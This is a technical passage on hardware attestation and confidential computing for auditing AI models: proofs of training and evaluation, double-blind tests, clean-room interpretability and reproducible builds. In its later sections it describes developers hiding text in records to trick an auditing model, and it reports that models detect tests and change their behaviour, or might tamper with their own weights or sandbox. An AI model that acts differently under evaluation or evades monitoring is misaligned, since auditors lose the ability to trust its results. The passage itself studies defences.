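The hospital wrote the question and received the response, so it can compute both of those hashes itself. It then compares h(M) with the hash from the January audit. In a longer conversation the model's answer also depends on what came before, C, so PAL\*M has a separate definition for chat sessions:

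r = M(K(C ‖ q))

Signed: h(q), h(M), h(K), h(r), h(C with q and r added), [GPU attestation]

In every case the verifier sees the name of the operation, the hashes, and the evidence about the virtual machine and the GPU. The weights, the training data and the settings stay with the developer. The verifier needs a reference value for each hash that matters, because "this model scored 70 on the test with this hash" means little if the developer wrote an easy test.

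Scores, short questions and common settings are easy to guess, so hashing them does little to keep them private. If scores run from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, anyone can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches h(s). PAL\*M's definitions do not include a secret random number, so a developer who wanted to keep a score private would have to add one.

PAL\*M separates the person who requests an operation from the verifiers, who may check the evidence months later. A later verifier cannot supply a nonce in advance, so Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend a challenge based on the time instead. They still want nonces for single answers, because a developer could ask the model the same question ten times and present only the best answer. Verifiers could publish short-lived nonces, or accept only proofs of whole sessions, which also commit to the earlier answers. Evaluations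 have the same weakness, because a developer could run a test repeatedly with slightly different models and show only the best result, which would still have a valid signature.

### Linking one proof to the next

A single proof often says too little. If the hospital knows that model M₂ wrote an answer, it still needs to know whether M₂ is any good. Both Laminator and PAL\*M let a verifier join several proofs into a chain by matching hashes:

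| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dataset D and settings | Model M₁ |
| Fine-tuning | Model M₁ and dataset D′ | Model M₂ |
| Evaluation | Model M₂ and test E | Score s |
| Inference | Model M₂ and question q | Answer r |

Each row is a separate attestation, and different machines may have produced them months apart. The verifier checks the signature on each row, then checks that the output hash for M₁ in the first row equals the input hash for M₁ in the second, and so on down the table. If everything matches, the verifier can conclude, without seeing the model or the data, that the answer r came from a model that the developer trained on D and fine-tuned on D′, and that scored s on test E.

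Because an attested program carried out the training, the chain shows that the data produced the weights, which separate hashes of the two would not show. The chain covers only the steps run inside a TEE. If a developer downloads a model and fine-tunes it, the proof starts with the downloaded file and does not cover the model's earlier training.

A chain also makes it harder to pass off one model's test result as another's. Suppose the developer quantises M₂ after the evaluation and serves the smaller model M₃. The hash attached to the hospital's answers no longer matches the one in the evaluation. A proof of quantisation would show that M₃ came from M₂, but the score would still apply only to M₂, so the hospital could reasonably ask for a new evaluation. An attested run of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, took less than 15 minutes on the models that Chantasantitam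 and colleagues tested.

Computation cannot verify some claims, such as that a dataset came from a lawful source or suits a medical use. Duddu and colleagues combine their attestations with certificates from organisations that the verifier trusts, and call the package an assertion bundle. Certificates must also specify which measurer is trusted to measure which property. Otherwise a developer could write a program that always reports 99% accuracy and run it in a genuine TEE, which would sign the report. In Laminator's prototype, the list of trusted measurers for each property is built into the verifier's software.

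Even with an honest measurer, an attestation proves only that a computation took place. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. An attestation can show that the developer used code for this method, but if the code has a bug, the model may not provide the promised privacy.

### Hashing a dataset that does not fit in memory

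The proofs for training and fine-tuning depend on a hash of the dataset, which is hard to compute when the dataset is large. The Pile, a public collection of training text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes, while the virtual machine in PAL\*M's tests had 128 gigabytes of memory. Training software therefore usually leaves the data on disk and reads each record as needed, which is called memory mapping.

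The developer controls the disk, which lies outside the TEE. If the measurer hashed the whole dataset before training, the developer could swap the files before the training software read them. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing each record as the training software reads it.

Training software normally shuffles its data. A running hash like the one in a measured boot depends on the order of its inputs, so two honest runs on the same data would give different hashes, and neither would match a reference value.

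The solution comes from Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*. They wanted a processor with a tiny amount of trusted storage to detect tampering in a large external memory. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter and items can repeat, and a multiset hash gives the same result for the same collection in any order. PAL\*M uses a version that multiplies the hashes of the individual records:

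H(D) = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … × h(record n, n) mod p

Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The measurer only needs to store one running product, however large the dataset is.

Suppose p is 101 and three records have the hashes 7, 12 and 30. Their product is 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. Reading the records in any other order also gives 96. If someone alters the last record so that its hash becomes 31, the product is 2,604 and the remainder is 79, which exposes the change.

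With such a small prime, cheating would be easy, because three records with the hashes 96, 1 and 1 would also give 96. PAL\*M instead uses a 2,048-bit prime. Clarke and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, finding two collections with the same result is as hard as the discrete logarithm problem, for which nobody knows a practical method at that size. This version also needs no secret key, so a verifier who has the dataset can compute the reference value.

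The number beside each record in the formula is its position in the dataset. Without it, the developer's disk could return record 9 when the training software requested record 4, and vice versa, and the product would be the same. This would let the developer choose the order of the training data, which Chantasantitam and colleagues point out can affect how fairly a model treats different groups. Because the measurer includes the position it requested with each record, the swap changes the product.

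The method assumes that the training software reads every record exactly once. For operations that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a tree of hashes, which takes more work for each record. The owner of a dataset may have published an ordinary hash, which will not match the multiset hash. PAL\*M therefore includes a proof of binding, in which the measurer computes both hashes from the same data and signs them together. Producing this proof took about five and a half minutes for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of 74 million records of text from books.

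### What the proofs cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran each test five times in a single virtual machine with one H100. They trained only GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch. They fine-tuned and tested three larger models: Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, with about 4 billion each. They compared each job with the same job run on the same confidential machine without PAL\*M, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

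| Operation | Overhead with the data in protected memory | Overhead with the data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning the three larger models | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Testing them on MMLU | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Testing them on translation | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Preparing a dataset for training | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Computing statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 42.5% |

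The overhead was 4.8% for quantising Llama, between 3.8% and 11.4% for chat sessions of 50 prompts, and between 46% and 66% for single-prompt proofs.

The paper's abstract gives the overhead for common operations as under 11%. Two Llama results slightly exceed this, at 11.2% for MMLU with the data on disk and 11.4% for a chat session. The percentages are shares of the total time with PAL\*M rather than the time without it, which makes large overheads look smaller. The single Llama prompt with a 66% overhead took 43.3 seconds instead of 14.5, about three times as long.

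The relative overhead differed so much because hashing a record from disk took 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the operation, while the time for other work varied widely. Fine-tuning took 200 to 380 milliseconds per record, and translation took several seconds. Computing statistics took less than 4 milliseconds, so hashing made up a large part of the total. However, a developer has to produce the proofs about a dataset only once and can then reuse them for every model trained on it.

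Hashing would probably remain practical for much larger training runs. Each record in the GPT-2 run held 1,024 tokens, so a trillion tokens would make about a billion records. One processor core would hash them in 28 days, and 64 cores would take less than half a day.

For a single prompt, the main overhead was hashing the model. Hashing Llama's 15 gigabytes and the other inputs took 27 seconds for one prompt and 28 seconds in total for a session of 50. A service could hash the weights once, when it loads them, and then sign each answer with an attested key, as in Laminator's remedy. Hashing the largest models even once would still be slow, taking about half an hour for 1,000 gigabytes at the speed in these tests.

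Chantasantitam and colleagues tried a faster multiset hash based on elliptic curves, which cut hashing time in the statistics test by 47%. Its running time depends on the data, which could leak information, so they recommend it only for public datasets. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves hashing to the GPU, where it runs up to 269 times as fast as their CPU baseline for models and up to 180 times as fast for datasets. One of its methods adds hashes instead of multiplying them, so it also gives the same result in any order. Sentry was designed to protect honest users from tampered downloads, and it assumes that the machine doing the checking is secure. A verifier who distrusts the developer would need it to run on a GPU inside a TEE, which Gan and Ghodsi suggest as an extension.

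### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with the Tamarin prover, a program that searches a protocol's possible message sequences for one that breaks a stated rule. They assumed an attacker who controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor, and who can read, change, withhold or repeat anything that passes through them.

They asked Tamarin to prove that the attacker never learns the signing keys, and that a verifier accepts a quote only if:

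- the virtual machine it describes was really installed
- Intel's quoting enclave signed it, after checking the processor's report
- the inputs had been loaded into protected memory
- the output came from applying the stated operation to those inputs.

Tamarin confirmed the rules for data in memory and data on disk, with public outputs and with private ones. Each of the four versions took less than 90 seconds.

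This is good evidence that a developer cannot get a false claim accepted by exploiting the sequence of messages, but it does not cover the code that runs the training or testing. The formal model treats training or testing as a single abstract function that always gives the right answer, so it would not reveal a bug in the program that marks the MMLU exam. It also assumes that Intel's components can be trusted. It treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it cannot show what would happen if the developer connected a different GPU later.

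The Tamarin model also assumes perfect hashes. Tamarin's result that private outputs stay secret does not account for guessing, so it holds in the model even for a score that anyone could find by trying every possible value.

Chantasantitam and colleagues proved by hand the central claim about multiset hashing, that equal results mean equal data, and entered it into Tamarin as an assumption. They argue that anyone who gave the measurer a wrong record and still reached the correct final product would have found two different collections with the same hash, which is supposed to be infeasible. In the Tamarin model, the records arrive in numerical order, while the proof by hand allows any order.

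The threat model excludes side channels, denial of service and physical attacks such as TEE.fail. A developer with an extracted signing key could forge every proof in the chain.

### Changes after the measurement

The formal proof also assumes that the attested software keeps running as written. This is a risky assumption when the software has to open files supplied by the party it is checking. A developer who knows of a bug in the library that loads model files could build a file that exploits it and takes control of the measurer from inside the TEE. The processor measured the program before it opened the file, so the measurement would still match, and the developer could obtain a genuine signature on a false score. The verifier would see the malicious file's hash but could not inspect the file itself, because the scheme is designed to keep the model private.

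Chantasantitam (2026), in *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, lists malicious model files and changes to the weights in memory among the attacks that current attestation cannot detect. Changes in memory matter particularly for a service that hashes its weights only once. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, report that bugs that could enable such attacks are common in popular libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. They also describe attacks on routing, the step that decides which of several models answers a request. An attacker who corrupts routing could send the hospital's question to a cheaper model without altering any measured file.

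EVOLVE is a system that watches the program as it runs. Before deployment, a tool rewrites the program to send nearly all memory writes, and all calls whose destinations are computed at run time, through a monitor first. The monitor sits in the virtual machine's firmware, so the processor measures it at the start. It tracks which part of memory holds each model's code and which part holds the output. If the hospital has asked for model A but model B's code tries to write the output, the monitor blocks the write and records a violation.

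The monitor keeps four flags, which show that the requested operation started, that it finished, that no forbidden write took place, and that no forbidden call took place. The processor signs the flags together with the input and the output, and the verifier rejects the result unless all four equal 1. The researchers used the proof tool F\* to verify the small functions that make these decisions, but not the rest of the monitor.

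EVOLVE has so far protected only small classifiers running on a CPU, and the largest was 29 megabytes. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The added time never exceeded 2 milliseconds, but a program that writes to memory more often would slow down more. Language models are harder to protect because the monitor cannot track what a GPU writes to its own memory. Nvidia's drivers also need a full operating system, which EVOLVE does not yet support. Until someone extends it, a proof about a language model depends on the loading and serving software having no exploitable bugs.

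### Training on many machines

PAL\*M's other large gap is proofs of distributed training, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work. Developers train frontier models on thousands of GPUs, but PAL\*M's tests used one. Each machine could hash its own share of the data, and multiplying these multiset hashes together would give a hash of the whole dataset. But a verifier would also need to know that the machines exchanged their results correctly and that none of them was corrupt.

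*Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a partial solution, a system for attesting the progress of a training run. In tests, the system detected attacks on the training data of models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The tests covered two common ways of dividing the work among GPUs, one in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and one in which each holds a part. The paper describes the system as ready for academic and open-weight models, which are far smaller than the frontier models that regulators worry about most.

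*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that training large models inside TEEs is impractical, partly because many types of AI chip still lack them. In its design, the developer trains on ordinary hardware, saves the model's state at regular intervals and gives the client a hash of each saved state. The client can later choose a stretch of training between two saved states and have a TEE repeat it. If repeating the training from the first state does not produce the second, the training record is false. Only the machine that repeats the training needs a TEE, but the client has direct evidence only about the stretches it chose to check.

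## Testing a private model with private tests

The designs described so far prove that a model earned its score, but the developer runs the test and can read the questions, which auditors often need to keep secret. Ordinary testing also exposes the questions. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators have black-box access, which means they send questions through an interface and see only the answers. Every question therefore reaches the developer's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a developer who promises to keep no logs could accidentally let questions into a later model's training data. The paper cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models examined.

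A TEE can keep both the developer's model and the auditor's test secret. Trask and colleagues explain this with a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that reads both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts the program in a TEE, and both check the attestation before sending in their balances. In an audit, the developer sends in the model, the auditor sends in the test, and the program releases a score.

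### Carrying the result through to the user

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a protocol that continues after the audit, so that the hospital can connect each answer to the score. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and the questions. At each later stage, a TEE starts from a public software image and attests to a fresh public key, which the developer and the auditor use to encrypt their uploads.

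1. The developer uploads the model, M. If M is too large for the audit machine, the TEE quantises it into a smaller model, M′, returns M′ to the developer in encrypted form, and signs a statement linking the two hashes.
2. The developer uploads M′ to a second TEE, and the auditor uploads the test. The TEE runs the test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code in the test or the model from altering the rest of the program. It then signs a single overall result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
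3. To serve users, a third TEE downloads the signed statements and includes them in its own attestation. The developer uploads the model again. The TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash does not match the statements. Otherwise it answers the hospital's encrypted questions, and signs each answer together with the question, the model's hash and the audit result.

The statements from the first two stages go into a transparency log, a public record where people can add entries but can't secretly change or remove them. If the developer tries to load a different model in June, the third TEE will not serve it. The hospital can also keep the signed answers and, if one is harmful, show a regulator exactly what the audit missed.

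The optional first stage gives a weaker guarantee than the other two because it lets the developer serve the full model M based on a test of M′.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran the model on a CPU inside AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They used Llama-3.1-8B with each weight reduced to four bits, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same four-bit model on ordinary CPUs and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

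| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary machine, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary machine, 8 CPU cores | L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times is for the ordinary four-core machine. Isolation accounts for little of the enclave's extra cost, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of cores without isolation. The enclave needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the price, and the rest came from running a language model on a CPU.

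GPUs with confidential modes have since made these overheads obsolete. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to have about fivefold overhead, but later tests by Asad and Grunseid found far less. The protocol does not depend on Amazon's hardware, and Schnabl and colleagues say it would also work on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

Most audit schemes of this kind have needed a custom protocol that rebuilds the chain of trust for each new combination of parties and secrets. *Cove*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, breaks audits into reusable attested steps that people can combine. Its three examples are serving a model with proof of its capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and verifying capabilities between two parties. The open-source version runs on Intel TDX, and the researchers have demonstrated the confidential benchmark from start to finish.

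### The Google DeepMind pilot

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined helped Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute run an evaluation in a TEE, the first such trial between a leading developer and a government. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took less than two hours once the model and data were in place.

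*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August a pilot with Google DeepMind that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

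The tests ran in Google's cloud on a machine with Intel TDX and a single Nvidia H100. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the exchange. Either side can start the enclave, but doing so gives it only the power to switch the enclave off. Each side checks the signed hash of the software and can upload a mock version of its model or test, so the other can write code that works with it. Both then upload the real files and review each other's code. The enclave executes nothing until both sides approve the run.

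Reviewing the code is difficult because it may be secret too. The code that runs a model can reveal how the developer designed it, and grading code can reveal the auditor's methods. But if the auditor cannot read the developer's code, the auditor cannot rule out that it copies the test questions and sends them out. A language model is a long series of standard mathematical operations from public libraries such as PyTorch, and the developer's secret is how those operations fit together. PySyft therefore lets the developer black out the sensitive lines, while a tool called syft-restrict attests that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network.

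Google could not fully apply this method to Gemini. Some of the model's code uses proprietary operations that would have taken too much engineering work to replace. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code or limit it to the approved list. Google told AVERI about this gap, and AVERI accepted it. The gap matters because a TEE protects its contents from outsiders but does not automatically protect two programs inside it from each other. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) proposes explicit, verifiable rules for how such programs may interact and when data may leave. It criticises an existing platform, Cocos AI, because its signed manifest lists the programs and datasets but does not control how data move between them.

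AVERI also had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google's services signed and checked the attestation report. The guest operating system's source code is open, but outsiders could not rebuild it and get the same hash because each build includes a private signing key. Trask and colleagues say that a TEE protects users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so it had physical control of the machine that was supposed to keep secrets from it. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail are most worrying in that situation, although nothing suggests that Google attempted one.

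The attestation also does not show that the uploaded weights were the ones Google's customers use. To establish that, an auditor needs either a reference value or a service that checks the hash, as in the third stage of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol.

Trask and colleagues, who include staff of all the participating organisations, do not publish the scores, the number of prompts or the financial cost. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement in the pilot. In their experience, the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review. Models with trillions of parameters will also need groups of attested machines, which the team has yet to try. The pilot is good evidence that a large developer will put proprietary weights into such an arrangement, but much weaker evidence that the arrangement would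 stop a determined developer from reading the questions.

### Looking inside the model

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that auditors must study a model's internal workings to find risks that its answers may not reveal. Developers resist this because it could expose the weights, and even the size of the weights file can be a trade secret.

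Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, published a white paper in 2026 that proposes doing this work in a TEE. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design, which they call a verifiable clean room. They work for Tinfoil, the company whose platform Pour Demain used. As in the DeepMind pilot, the developer brings the weights and the auditor brings the test, but the auditor can also use four methods that depend on the model's internals:

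- Activation capture copies the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a question.
- Representation steering changes those numbers to see how the answer changes.
- Expert-routing analysis applies to models divided into many specialised parts, and records which parts handle each question.
- Input gradients measure how strongly each part of the question affects the output.

An auditor might use the first method to look for signs that the model recognises a question as a test, and the second to see whether the model behaves differently when those signs are suppressed. Separate controls restrict and record what the auditor can take out of the enclave.

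Pour Demain tried this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. It read the model's activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Confidential mode slowed the model by 6.7% in normal use and by 33.4% with the tool attached. The tool runs small pieces of code after each layer, which stops the serving software from batching the GPU's commands. Batching kept the overhead low in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

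These percentages compare confidential mode with the same job outside it, so they leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. In one set of timings, a job took 0.445 seconds with normal software and no confidential mode, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both. Inspecting the model in a TEE took almost five times as long as running it normally. That would be too slow for serving customers, but an auditor who needs a few thousand answers could probably accept the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could slow down only the layers under study.

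### Letting an open model read the records

Benchmarks cannot answer some of an auditor's questions, such as whether a developer trained on private conversations. The answer is in the developer's records, which the developer does not want outsiders to read. In a 2026 design called auditor-in-a-box, a language model reads the records inside a TEE. The model has open weights, so the auditor and the developer can both examine it beforehand.

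The auditor and the developer first write and sign a plan that lists every step in order, including the exact instructions to the model, the code to run and the form of the output. Each side then encrypts its data with a key that only the TEE can use. When the auditor submits a question, the TEE checks that the plan allows it, has the model answer it from the records, and passes the answer through a final filter. That filter can be ordinary code that lets through only one bit of information, "yes" or "no". An auditor might, for example, receive one bit a week about whether the developer is training on its model's written reasoning.

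The same arrangement could limit a developer's power over its customers. A developer that wants to monitor conversations for misuse usually has to keep them in a form its staff can read. Here it would store them encrypted under the TEE's key and could ask only the kinds of question the customer had agreed to. In the demonstration, the developer learns only what share of a user's conversations are about work.

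The reading model will sometimes be wrong, so the design lets developers appeal. If the TEE flags a developer by mistake, for instance because a harmless project name looks like a real person's name, the developer can correct the data that caused the confusion or propose a second question whose answer would clear it up. The TEE runs the new check under instructions that both sides have signed. A public log records both failed and successful appeals, so others can see if a developer keeps adjusting its records until one version passes.

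Using an open model also lets a dishonest developer practise on its own copy until it finds text that tricks the model into giving the wrong answer, and then hide that text in its records. The design makes this attack harder to prepare, for example by choosing at random among several models and letting each side add a secret filter that looks for such tricks. Nobody has yet tested the design against a serious opponent. The prototype lets anyone log in as both parties, so it demonstrates the procedure but not its security.

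Even a correct answer covers only the records that the developer supplies. The design relies on human auditors with wider access, who return periodically to check whether the developer has left anything out.

### Why a short output limits leakage

A limit on the output protects secrets even if the parties have missed something malicious in the code. An output of k bits has only 2ᵏ possible values. Suppose the secret is a six-digit code, which a thief has a one in a million chance of guessing. A one-bit output can at most sort the codes into two groups. The thief makes the best guess for whichever group comes up, so the chance of success is at most two in a million. In general:

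chance of guessing the secret after the output ≤ 2ᵏ × chance before

This holds whatever the program does with the secret, as long as only the k bits leave the TEE. Over n runs, a thief can learn at most n × k bits, even if they choose each question after seeing the previous answer.

A test score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, which is just under ten bits. Even if the test code were malicious, the scores from a thousand audits could therefore reveal at most about 1.2 kilobytes of a model. A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each takes up a terabyte, so the scores pose little risk to the developer.

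Longer outputs give much less protection. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer can carry about 8,300 bits. In the DeepMind pilot, AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so full answers left the enclave, as they do whenever a customer uses an API. Raw activations are larger still, since a layer that produces 6,000 16-bit numbers outputs 96,000 bits for a single token. A clean room that exported activations freely would soon lose the protection that small outputs give, so it is safer to analyse them inside and release only a summary.

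Limiting the length of the answers also does little to protect small secrets. A one-bit answer can reveal whether a developer trained on a particular customer's files, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one record among a million. The parties therefore also have to agree on which questions the auditor may ask and how many.

They also have to count everything the recipient can observe. If the program can reply "yes", "no" or "error", it has three possible outputs and can reveal about 1.6 bits. If it finishes within an hour and the recipient can see when to the nearest second, the timing could reveal almost 12 more bits. Releasing the answer at a fixed time would prevent this leak. Auditor-in-a-box has a similar leak in its appeals log, where the model writes a summary of a few words for each successful appeal. Five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could reveal 66 bits, far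 more than the answer under appeal.

### What a genuine score can miss

A TEE can run a bad test correctly and sign the result. The signature proves that the model got the score, but the hospital may take the score to mean more than it does. MLCommons warns that a model that does well on AILuminate is not necessarily safe, because a good result means only that the benchmark found no critical weaknesses. Experts write the benchmark's prompts to be clear and easy to assess, which makes them unlike much of what real users type.

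Chance also limits what a score can show. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the same four-bit model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU on different machines, which they attribute to randomness in how the model selects words. Rare failures are harder to measure. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 500 randomly chosen questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 dangerous answers per million similar questions. Only more questions can reduce this uncertainty, whether or not the result is signed.

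The more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This particularly affects tests for deception, where the model's good behaviour is itself in doubt. The hash does not help, because the weights are the same in both situations. Trask and colleagues suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But a hash taken at loading would miss such a change, so stopping the machine would require continuous monitoring like EVOLVE's.

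Secret tests solve part of this problem. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, or send those questions to a better-behaved model if the TEE holds only one model. They could still submit many versions and advertise the best. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top score. In a double-blind test, the auditor has to upload the questions for each run, so it at least knows how many attempts there were. However, a model may still recognise an unfamiliar question as a test from its style.

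Secrecy also makes it harder for others to judge the test. The hospital sees only a hash of the questions and a score, so it cannot tell whether the questions were difficult or relevant. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the regulator reviews the test beforehand, so the hospital has to trust the regulator's judgement as well as the hardware. An auditor could also publish old questions once a new set has replaced them.

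White-box access is the main way to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, and Apollo Research argues that auditors now need it. An auditor who can read and change a model's activations does not have to rely on its behaviour alone. But the auditor still has to decide what to look for, and a search for known signs of deception may miss an unfamiliar kind.

Auditors could also check what the model does in real use by having an auditor-in-a-box search encrypted customer conversations for dangerous answers and release only a count. This would catch some models that behave well only in tests, but not until they had given dangerous answers to customers, and only if the model reading the conversations recognised those answers as dangerous.

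## Analysing the software that an attestation names

All of these designs depend on the verifier knowing what some program does. Attestation shows only that a program with a particular hash ran, so someone has to analyse the program's code and then connect the analysis to the hash.

### From source code to a known hash

Reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write. The processor hashes the binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source. The hospital, or an expert it trusts, can connect the two in four steps:

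1. Review the source code.
2. Compile it and calculate the measurement that the resulting binary should produce.
3. Check that the developer has listed this measurement in a public log of releases.
4. Compare it with the measurement in the server's quote.

The second step needs a reproducible build, which means that the same source always produces exactly the same binary. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible. For example, a compiler may write the date or the name of its working folder into the binary, which changes the hash.

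Few customers will do this work themselves. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a few experts could do it and publish the measurements they have confirmed. The log protects customers who rely on the experts' work. If a developer made a backdoored version for one hospital, the hospital's software would reject it unless its measurement was in the log. If the measurement was there, the experts would notice a release they had not checked.

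In practice the process usually fails at the second step. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 applications that run in TEEs. For 88 of them, outsiders lacked the source code, a reference value or both, so they could not compare measurements. Of the other 27, seven produced the right measurement when the researchers followed the public instructions, and three more did so after the developers supplied missing details. The researchers could not reproduce the other 105 of the 115 applications (91%), even with the developers' help.

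The sample is skewed towards older software. It includes 95 applications for SGX and only three for TDX. More than a quarter of the projects are academic prototypes, none of which was reproducible, but even among the other projects only 12% were reproducible.

Most of the causes the researchers identified were mundane. One Microsoft framework matched only after its developers revealed the folder path on their build server. Two other projects created a new security certificate during every build, which made each binary unique. The SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private contracts, included a signature made with an undisclosed key, so nobody else could reproduce that version. Its newer version for AMD processors was reproducible, but on TDX only two of the five measurements matched. Ten of the twelve developers Wilde and colleagues interviewed did not prioritise reproducibility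 or consider it during development.

Another way to connect the source to the binary is to run the compiler inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the hash of the binary (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025, *Attestable Builds*). The build only has to happen once, so it doesn't matter if a second build would produce a different file. But the verifier has to trust the TEE's hardware and the compiler inside it. The verifier also needs to know the right measurement for the build program, as *Kettle* (2026) points out. *Kettle* therefore makes that program reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it and check the measurement.

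Attested builds also help when the source is secret, as it usually is for a commercial AI service. In Imamura's design, a second TEE runs analysis tools on the private source and signs the results together with the source's hash. The verifier checks that this hash matches the one in the build statement and that the binary's hash matches the server's quote. The verifier thus learns, without seeing the source, that the running program came from source that passed certain checks.

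The value of that conclusion depends on the checks. A clean run of fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong during that run. Imamura advises verifiers to specify in advance which tools and settings they require, instead of accepting whichever results the developer presents. The prototype covers only the audit step, running a scanner for common security mistakes on a Python script.

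### When the hash leaves something out

A verifier who fully understands a program may still be wrong about what the server does, because the program's behaviour can also depend on settings files, environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) and other files it loads later. If the hardware measures the program but not the setting that turns the safety filter off, the attestation is the same whether the filter is on or off. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail, since an attacker can exploit them without breaking the chip or the hash function.

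The best documented case is WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses language models to summarise people's messages. It runs on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, and Meta promises that its own staff cannot read the messages. Before the launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to test that promise against dishonest insiders. Six consultants spent February 2025 on the review, with full access to the source code and the running machines. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, list 28 problems, eight of them of high severity. These are five of the eight:

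| Problem | What could have gone wrong | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine read startup settings from an unmeasured file | An insider could make it run unapproved code | It accepts only a fixed list of settings and checks their contents |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe attached hardware | False tables could expose protected memory | The measurement now includes the tables' expected hash |
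| Attestations had no nonce | An attacker who broke into one session could reuse its attestation | Each attestation includes a random number from the user's app |
| The app believed the firmware's own claim about its security updates | Old, vulnerable firmware could pass as updated | The app checks the version in AMD's certificate |
| The virtual machine did not check the GPU's attestation | Nothing showed that the GPU was genuine and in confidential mode | It checks the GPU before starting the service |

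The first two are cases of incomplete measurement. In both, the attestation would have stayed valid during the attack, so checking it would not have caused a user's app to refuse the connection.

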